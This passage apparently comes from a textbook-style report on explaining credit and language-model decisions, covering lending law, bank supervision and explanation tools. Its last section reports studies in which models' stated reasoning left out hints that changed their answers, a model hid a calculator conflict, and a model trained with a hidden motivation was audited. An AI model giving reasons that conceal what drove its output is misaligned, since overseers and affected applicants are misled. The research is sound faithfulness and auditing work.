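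The lender can obtain its own figures by adapting the design in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reveals information in stages to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. A loan officer would record a decision on an old application before seeing the model's prediction, again after seeing it, and once more after seeing the explanation. The lender then counts how many decisions the explanation corrected and how many it made wrong. The test needs far more than five wrong predictions, and the officers should not know how many predictions are wrong. The paper also reports that the best form of support depends on the task, so a good result for loan refusals may not apply to fraud alerts.

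### Persuading people to use a model

A model has no business value if staff ignore it. LinkedIn had this problem with models that predict which business customers are likely to buy more. Its sales staff struggled to understand lists of attributions for features with names like "hire_cntr_s3". *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that turns such lists into sentences. The system calculates attributions with a method such as LIME or SHAP, groups related features, and inserts their values into templates written by people. It then ranks the sentences by their largest attribution and removes near-duplicates. For example, a salesperson might read that views per job advertisement rose from 200 to 300 last month.

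Staff clicked on the new alerts, which included explanatory sentences, more often than on older alerts based on fixed rules. The click rate was 2.3% against 1.7% in one line of business, and 5.9% against 2.4% in another. But the new alerts also came from a different prediction method, so the sentences may not have caused the increase.

LinkedIn then ran a three-month test in which it randomly split each salesperson's accounts into two groups and showed alerts for only one.

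| Product and measure | With alerts | Without alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job slots, share of sales opportunities won | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job slots, average spending per account | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
| Recruiter licences, share of sales opportunities won | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
| Recruiter licences, average spending per account | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alerts had no effect. All four differences favour the alerts, but none has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. For spending on job slots, the published standard errors imply a p-value far below the reported 0.074, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. The recruiter test took place during the COVID-19 hiring freezes, when there were few sales to compare.

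*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) reports a later, larger test, with six months of data from about 4,500 accounts in each group. Renewal bookings relative to target were 8.08% higher for accounts with scores and explanations than for accounts with neither. The paper gives no margin of error for this figure.

Neither test shows what the explanations contributed, because the control groups had no scores or alerts. The design may also exaggerate the benefit to the company. Each salesperson had some accounts with scores and some without, so extra time spent on one kind may have been taken from the other. Assigning each salesperson to a single condition would avoid this, but Jena and colleagues considered it unfair because it could affect salespeople's pay.

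They also report that 85% of sales staff adopted the system, meaning they looked at the scores at least once. Salespeople who became regular users had 20.4% higher renewal growth than colleagues who remained occasional users. The researchers matched the two groups on region, experience, account size and other characteristics, but ambitious salespeople may check the scores more often and also sell more for other reasons.

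The explanatory sentences could also raise sales without being faithful to the model, because a salesperson can mention a rise in views per job whether or not the model relied on it. This matters little when preparing for a sales call, but it matters when a loan officer uses such sentences to judge whether a refusal is sound. A firm could find out what staff are responding to by giving one group the score alone, another the score with an explanation, and a third the score with facts about the customer that an experienced colleague considers relevant.

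Industry-wide adoption figures are even harder to interpret. The Bank of England's 2024 survey found that most financial firms using AI used explainability methods, but it counted firms rather than decisions. A bank whose developers run SHAP once before launch counts the same as one that shows attributions to every loan officer. The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues suggest that use by developers was more common, at least in 2019.

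## Giving reasons to customers and regulators

A refused loan applicant who doubts the reasons in the lender's letter can't open the file or query the model again, as a loan officer could, so the lender has to get the reasons right before sending them. Credit is a good test of using explanation tools to give such reasons because US lenders have had to provide them since the 1970s, and the rules are detailed enough to compare with the tools' output.

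### What US credit law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for adverse action. Adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. Lenders call the statement of reasons an adverse action notice. They can send it with the decision or tell the applicant how to get it.

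Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to contain the principal reasons. "You did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough. The regulation's Official Interpretations add that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the decision on a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors in that system and must include every principal one. The lender has to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she won't see how it relates to repaying a loan, but doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

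A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires disclosure of up to four key factors that lowered a credit score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Listing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they may not be why the lender refused the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model was no defence. The CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not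 to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the official notice, which says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Lenders still have to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which are both still in force. But they have lost the CFPB's only detailed statement on post-hoc tools, which was in these circulars, and they may now face less risk that the agency will pursue them over inaccurate reasons.

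The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes disparate impact, under which a practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, whatever the lender intended. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Cooley lists no changes to adverse action notices. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have challenged the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

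The change matters for explanations because a notice cannot replace a disparate-impact analysis. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking features that stand in for a protected characteristic. A notice may correctly give "your cards are close to their limit" as a reason, but it can't show whether this feature leads the lender to refuse one ethnic group more often than another. That requires comparing decisions across groups.

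*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage professionals, reports a further change, a CFPB "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. The circular's number and content are so similar to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two. A lender should find the original document before citing it, though the duty to give accurate reasons is the same whether or not the new circular exists.

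### From attributions to a letter

A lender takes several steps to turn attributions into a lawful letter, and it can make an error at each one. In the loan example, the refused applicant has high debt, a recent late payment and a short credit history. Her risk is 60%, and the lender refuses anyone at 35% or above.

The lender has to begin by choosing a reference applicant or group. The Official Interpretations describe two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who passed or only just passed, specifically those at or slightly above the minimum score. The other compares them with the average among all applicants. Any method that gives substantially similar results is acceptable too. These methods assume a scorecard in which each factor has its own points. Shapley values can make the same comparisons for a model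 with interactions:

| Reference for the refused applicant | Debt | Late payment | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with none of the problems | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Someone with high debt only | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| All eight types of applicant | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| The three approved types closest to the cut-off | 20 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| The one approved type closest to the cut-off | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If the lender compares her with a customer who also has high debt, debt is not listed as a reason, even though she would have got the loan without the debt. If it compares her with the approved type of customer closest to the cut-off, who has a late payment and a short history, debt is the only reason listed. The two official methods, shown in the third and fourth rows, rank debt and the late payment in opposite orders.

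All five rows are correct calculations, so testing the tool for errors will not settle which to use. The high-debt reference is hard to defend because it leaves out a factor that was enough by itself to change the decision. An applicant is most likely to ask why she was refused when others were approved, and people who narrowly passed are a sensible reference for answering that. But a reference made up of a single type of applicant is too narrow, as the last row shows. The lender should also choose the reference and record it in writing before it sees the letters, so that nobody can pick one to keep an awkward reason out.

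The next step is to group related features. Suppose a model uses card balances from each of the last three months, and each balance adds 4 points to an applicant's risk, while a late payment adds 9. The late payment would come first in a list of separate features, but the three balances add up to 12 points and would come first if grouped. The grouped list is better because the applicant would regard her card debt as one problem. But if the lender grouped late payments with short history as "credit history", she could no longer tell from the letter which of them counted. Features with opposite signs can also cancel out. A group made up of +8 and −7 adds up to only 1, and might drop off the list although one of its features raised the risk considerably.

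The lender then ranks the groups that raised the risk and gives the largest as its reasons. The Official Interpretations set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. Small errors in the attributions therefore matter most around the fourth and fifth places. The lender must also check that the model's score determined the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) notes that lenders may combine scores with fixed rules and human judgement. If a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy in the past year, the bankruptcy is the reason, and attributions for the score are irrelevant.

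Translating the features into words is easy to get wrong. One of the reasons on Regulation B's sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income". If the model scores an applicant on how much of her card limits she has used and not on her income, this phrase is wrong even though it is the closest one on the form. "You are using most of the credit available on your cards" would be accurate. A fixed phrase for each feature can also be wrong when the model penalises both high and low values. For example, a customer penalised for having too many accounts could get a letter saying she has too few.

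Finally, the lender should check the reasons by changing each one and rerunning the model. Removing any one of the applicant's three problems lowers her risk, so all three reasons are true. A feature that never changes the output, whatever the other features are, should not appear in the letter, even if conditional SHAP gives it credit.

If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and gives each four reasons, checking every reason takes 400,000 queries, which is a small job for a boosted-tree model. *SHAP in Practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on credit models, describes SHAP as code that must run daily and return stable results that can be defended to a risk manager. The lender should also store the model version, the reference cases and the attributions for each letter. Otherwise it may be unable to reproduce the reasons when an applicant disputes them months later.

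### Why a true reason may not help the applicant

US courts have described two purposes for these notices. They discourage discrimination, because a lender knows it will have to explain its decisions, and they help people correct mistakes or improve their credit. The letter serves the second purpose best when it cites a fact that is wrong. If the applicant's late payment was her bank's error, she can have the record corrected and reapply with a risk of 25.

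If all the facts are right, the letter helps her much less. The lender lists the late payment, high debt and short history, but doesn't tell her that paying off the debt would be enough for approval, or that a longer history would leave her at 55, still far above the cut-off. She could spend two years building up a credit history and be refused again. The lender would have complied with the law, since it doesn't have to explain how a factor affected her.

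Advice to pay off the debt could also go out of date. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 35 to 28 in the meantime, her new risk of 30 would no longer be low enough. The reasons in her letter would still have been true when she received it.

A lender could also tell the applicant that, on the date of the decision, it would have approved the same application without the high debt. The lender can verify this exactly, with one query to the model for each change. But it would have to make clear that the statement isn't a promise about future applications, as the explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues are meant to do. Regulation B does not require such a statement, though European law comes closer to requiring one.

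### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a firm automates certain significant decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

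The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If the firm objects that the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

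Using a glass-box model therefore doesn't automatically satisfy the right. If the lender in the loan example sent the applicant its whole formula, she would have an exact description of the model but probably not an explanation in the Court's sense.

Surrogate models look risky under this ruling because a rule that imitates the black box is not the procedure the lender actually applied. A counterfactual that the lender has checked against the model seems safest, because it is exact for the applicant's case and the Court pointed to something like it. Shapley values are harder to assess because they follow from the model's real outputs, but an applicant cannot interpret them without knowing the reference. These assessments are inferences from the judgment's wording, since it doesn't assess particular tools or set an acceptable error rate.

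A lender can't necessarily avoid the right by having an employee sign off on each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a lender must do so even if its black-box model comes from a vendor. The right applies only where other EU law does not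 already provide it.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. Whether Article 86 was also postponed is open to some argument, because it is in a separate chapter from the main high-risk duties. Lenders have little reason to wait for the answer, because the GDPR right already applies.

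### When an approximation is good enough

The notice a US lender sends a customer lists reasons but not their attributions. If the correct attribution for debt is 20 and the tool calculates 19, the notice is the same. An approximation does harm only if it puts a wrong reason on the list or leaves out a principal one. The lender should therefore measure errors in the notices as well as in the attributions.

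For example, a lender could calculate the attributions for 1,000 refused applicants with enough samples that the results stop changing, then compare the resulting letters with those from its everyday settings. If the reasons differ in 30 cases, the error rate is 3%, or 3,000 letters a year for a lender with 100,000 annual refusals. That may be a good result by the standards of explanation research, but Regulation B gives each applicant a right to accurate reasons, with no allowance for a small share of inaccurate notices.

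For boosted trees, the interventional version of TreeSHAP removes sampling error. The lender still has to choose a reference to compare the applicant with, and more computing can't settle that choice because the law does not define a principal reason mathematically. A scorecard's points are exact, but the lender also has to decide whose points to compare with the applicant's before it can say which factor lowered her score the most.

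### What bank supervisors look for

Supervisors care less about individual letters than about whether a bank manages its models soundly. On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 15-year-old guidance, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

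Explanation tools come under "conceptual soundness", the part of validation that examines a model's design. A bank can sometimes assess the design by studying the theory behind the model. For other models, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. For example, a bank could benchmark its boosted trees against an EBM and investigate the applicants for whom the two models give different results.

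The guidance says complex models are likely to carry more inherent risk, and it advises banks to understand vendors' models even when the vendor withholds the code. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

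SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional neural network that scores applications but not a language model that reads applicants' letters. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse this exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern the least understood systems themselves. ECOA has no such exclusion, so a bank that refuses a loan because of a language model's output must give the applicant specific reasons, as any other lender must.

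On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework covers credit decisions. The framework treats explainability as one of many factors that may affect how risky a use of AI is, and warns that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain. It also says that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

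The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may still influence them, since banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Schroeder reports that examiners should focus on the consequences of mistakes rather than the model's sophistication. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model for internal use. By the same logic, a scorecard that refuses loans automatically could need tighter controls than a neural network that only helps to plan staffing.

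Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also objected that the framework doesn't hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary gives some support to the last point, because under the framework examiners should not require a bank to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the framework also suggests that a bank's board may set one.

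Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. US applicants largely have this right already, as the group argued in August when it urged regulators to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But applicants have no way to tell whether the explanation is accurate. The group's proposal for independent audits of lending models would address this more directly, because an auditor with access to the model could test the reasons given in a sample of letters to applicants.

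### Workable compliance or reasons nobody can contest

FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, argues that banks can meet their legal duties with complex models. In its 2026 framework, which drew on discussions with large banks that build such models, it calls the difficulties "not insurmountable". Refusing to use these models could also reduce access to credit. In earlier simulations, FinRegLab found that machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% at risk levels that mainstream lenders would accept. At 2023 levels, a 4% increase would mean about two million more credit-card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

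This is a serious benefit, but not all of it depends on black boxes. FinRegLab compared machine learning with traditional models, and EBMs are also machine learning. EBMs roughly matched boosted trees on the public credit datasets discussed earlier, so a lender might get most of the additional approvals from a glass-box model. The lender would also have exact contributions to use in its letters.

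In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess of Stanford worked with FinRegLab to evaluate products from seven technology companies and several open-source tools, including SHAP, on consumer lending models. They judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability, for both adverse action notices and fair-lending checks. Some tools provided useful information about complex models, but none was best at every task. The results support using post-hoc tools for notices only after testing the chosen tool on the lender's own model. FinRegLab's 2026 framework likewise advises lenders to validate each technique in the context where they will use it.

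Critics such as Leonelli argue that a post-hoc explanation gives an applicant nothing she can properly contest. How far this is true depends on what she wants to dispute.

A loan applicant who thinks the lender has the wrong facts needs only an accurate list of reasons. If the list cites a late payment, she can show that she paid on time, whether the lender used a scorecard or a neural network. If the reasons were inaccurate, she would try to correct the wrong record.

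A customer who suspects that the stated reason wasn't the real one can't query the model to check. She needs a regulator, a court or an auditor to do it for her. The ruling in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* helps her because it prevents a firm from refusing to show an authority its method simply by calling it a trade secret.

She may instead accept the facts and the reason but think that the late payment counted for too much. A black box puts her at the greatest disadvantage here. The late payment adds 15 points to the risk of someone without high debt and 35 points to hers. A lender can find both figures by querying the model, but with a real black box the lender could not show her the part of the calculation that adds the extra 20 points. An EBM would have a separate table for the combined effect of debt and late payments, and she or her lawyer could challenge the 20 points there.

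In the United States, however, she would probably never see that table. Regulation B doesn't require a lender to disclose how much each factor counted, so an applicant refused by an EBM could receive the same letter as one refused by a black box. For now, the EBM's transparency can mainly help the lender's own reviewers, its supervisors and any court that hears a dispute.

A lender with either type of model can make its refusal letters easier to contest by offering to rescore the application with corrected facts and report whether the decision changes. It should also track what share of the refusals it reviews are reversed this way. A share of one in five would show that the letters are helping people find errors that matter. If corrections almost never reverse a refusal, the records may be accurate or the letters may be giving misleading reasons, so the lender should have someone outside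 the model team check a sample of the letters.

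## Explaining the outputs of large language models

Suppose the lender also wants to use the letters that applicants send with their forms. It gives each letter to a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and asks for a summary and a recommendation. The lender could replace boosted trees with an EBM and perhaps lose nothing, but no glass-box model reads and writes free text nearly as well as a language model. A readable model based on word counts might sort letters by topic, but it could not write a summary explaining that an applicant lost one job and has since found another.

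Explanations are also harder to define for language models. The loan model turns a few features into one number, which SHAP can divide among those features. A language model takes in hundreds of words and may write hundreds more, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the whole letter and on everything the model has written so far. Someone has to choose which part of the output to explain, such as the recommendation or one doubtful sentence in the summary. US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, but a refused applicant is still entitled to accurate reasons.

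Four kinds of tool are available, and the access they need often settles which ones a firm can use:

| Tool | Access needed | Main cost | Main test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to parts of the prompt | Inputs and outputs | One model run for every altered prompt | Change the prompt and see whether the output changes as predicted |
| The model's stated reasons | The text it writes | Extra text for every answer | Plant a hint and see whether the reasons mention it |
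| Sparse dictionary of internal features | The model's internal activity | Training the dictionary and labelling its features | Rebuild the activity, then alter a feature and watch the output |
| Translation of internal activity into text | The internal activity, and a model to train on it | Training two more models, then hundreds of tokens per reading | Rebuild the activity from the text and check the text's claims |

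A lender that rents a model from a vendor can usually use only the first two.

### Attribution to parts of the prompt

The simplest method is to delete part of the prompt and run the model again. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the analyst has to run each version several times. Suppose she tests three sentences in an applicant's letter, with 20 runs per version:

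| Sentences removed | Recommendations to refuse (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| "I lost my job in March" | 18 |
| "I have had no work since spring" | 17 |
| Both sentences about work | 4 |
| "My sister will guarantee the loan" | 19 |

Removing either sentence about work makes almost no difference, because the other one carries the same information. Only removing both shows that unemployment is the main reason for the refusals. Letters contain far more repetition than application forms, so this problem is worse for text than for tables. Testing five versions took 100 runs, and a long letter has hundreds of pairs of sentences to test.

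*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) describes gSMILE, a method that extends LIME's approach to prompts. gSMILE makes altered versions of the prompt and measures how far each one moves the model's output, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Like LIME, it then fits a weighted linear model, which here predicts the size of this movement from the words that remain in the prompt. The result is a heatmap of the prompt's words.

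An analyst who measures the whole output doesn't have to choose one aspect of it, but the distance between two outputs may not match the difference she cares about. "The lender should approve this loan" and "the lender should not approve this loan" are nearly the same text but make opposite recommendations. A lender interested in the decision should measure how often the recommendation changes, as in the table above.

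Dehghani tests whether the attributions stay stable under small changes of wording, whether they are consistent between runs, and how well the linear model fits, and compares them with reference attributions. Some of the tests use 60 altered prompts, so explaining 1,000 letters would take 60,000 extra runs at one run per prompt. Dehghani calls the resulting attributions "human-aligned", but agreement with people's expectations shows that they are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. The lender can test faithfulness with the same removal test as for tables.

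### The model's own reasons

A language model can also write reasons itself. If the lender asks for reasons after the recommendation, the model writes text that had no part in producing the recommendation. Many current models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input, but it may omit some of what affected the answer.

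In the standard test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should therefore mention it. Researchers then report the share of these switches for which the model mentioned the hint.

In an early version of this test, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, led by Yanda Chen, tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where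 it used them, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length and apparent care of an explanation do not show that it is faithful.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of changed answers that mentioned the hint was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

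How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, and hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user 53.9% of the time. The second kind could easily occur in a bank. A loan officer might add "I'm inclined to refuse this one" to the prompt, and the model might then recommend refusal and cite the applicant's unstable income rather than the officer's remark.

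These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what the scorer counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that encouraged agreement with the user, some methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance. The difference between 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 89.9% for its successor is therefore not an exact measure of improvement, though it is probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

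In a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a lender that stores only the final answers loses most of the evidence. Some vendors show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

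The lender can run the test on its own task. It could take 200 old letters and ask the model for a recommendation on each, with and without the officer's remark. If 40 recommendations change to match the remark and the model's reasons mention it in only 10 of them, the reasons left out a decisive factor in the other 30. The test requires two runs per letter. The lender can easily fix the problem by keeping officers' opinions out of the prompt.

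A high score on hints doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Other researchers have cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not depend on that text. Young cites a study of Claude models in which the effect of such changes varied substantially between tasks, so a result from mathematics questions may not hold for loan letters.

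Newer models may have less need to write their reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Young's rates come from older and mostly smaller models, so a lender shouldn't apply them to the latest ones.

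Stated reasons can be made faithful by construction, at least for structured tasks. The language model translates the question into a program, and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. Young points out that this fails for open-ended reasoning that can't be written as a program. But the lender could use the same idea for its letters. The language model would only extract facts, such as "unemployed since March", and a scorecard would turn them into points. Nobody could fully explain how the model extracted a fact, but a loan officer could check it against the letter in seconds and follow each step from the facts to the decision.

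### Sparse dictionaries of internal features

The remaining tools analyze the model's internal activity. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Single activations are often hard to interpret. One common explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has activations, so each activation helps represent several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to separate these concepts. It learns a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features here are patterns of internal activity, not input variables.

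An analyst first runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activations h at one layer. She then trains two matrices, W and D:

z = TopK(W × h)
ĥ = D × z

W turns the activations h into a much longer list, TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and D uses what is left to compute ĥ, an approximation of the original activations. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. That is eight features for every number in the layer's activations.

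The features come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and suggest a label, such as "job loss". Dictionaries can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write the labels and help score them. This saves labour but adds another model that can be wrong.

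Faithfulness needs several tests because different parts of the explanation can fail. The rebuilt activations should be close to the original ones, or the dictionary is missing information. The label should predict which new texts activate the feature. If a feature labelled "job loss" also activates on lost keys and lost luggage, the label is too narrow, which the strongest examples alone might not reveal. Finally, the analyst should switch the feature off while the model reads an applicant's letter. If the recommendation stays the same, the feature may have been active without affecting it.

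Explaining a large language model's outputs through its internal features requires access to the model's activations, which vendors rarely give their customers. Even with access, a dictionary of these features can have gaps that are hard to predict, so the absence of a "postcode" feature doesn't prove that the model ignores postcodes.

Some researchers doubt that the dictionary is needed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, argues that the field misread the early evidence for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were once the network had later design improvements, with the same size and training data. If this holds for language models generally, analysts could study the model directly, without the approximation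 that a dictionary introduces. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and even if it is right, analysts would still have to trace how thousands of neurons combine to produce one recommendation.

### Translating internal activity into text

A dictionary gives its user a list of labels and strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that gives whole sentences instead. The tool uses two additional copies of the language model. The verbalizer takes in an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

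Training starts with examples. Another model summarises short texts, and the two copies learn to connect each summary with the activation at the end of its text. The verbalizer then writes new descriptions of many activations, and the training procedure reinforces the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor improves at the same time. Both try to reduce the average squared error L, from which the researchers calculate a score:

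score = 1 − L / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The initial training with summaries produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the description still fails to capture 30% of the variation in the activations.

This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

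The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflected anything that affected the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something real, although the 50% success rate suggests that it also missed or got wrong a good deal.

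The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular source that the text did not mention. The rate of such false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An analyst can check statements about the letter against the letter itself, but she has no such check for statements about what the model was calculating, which are the reason for using the tool.

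The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method based on dictionary features confirmed this. A lender's model could fail similarly by looking up an applicant's balance and then reporting a different figure. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. They led the team to suspect faulty training data, which it then found.

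Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which an automated auditor had to work out a model's hidden motivation. Researchers had trained the model to have this motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Using natural language autoencoders, and without access to the training data that had caused the habits, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The improvement is large, but an auditor that misses the cause at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden fault.

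The tool also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. If a letter has 500 tokens and each description takes 300, reading one layer of the model at every token would generate 150,000 tokens. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts, so an analyst has to choose a few important places to look.

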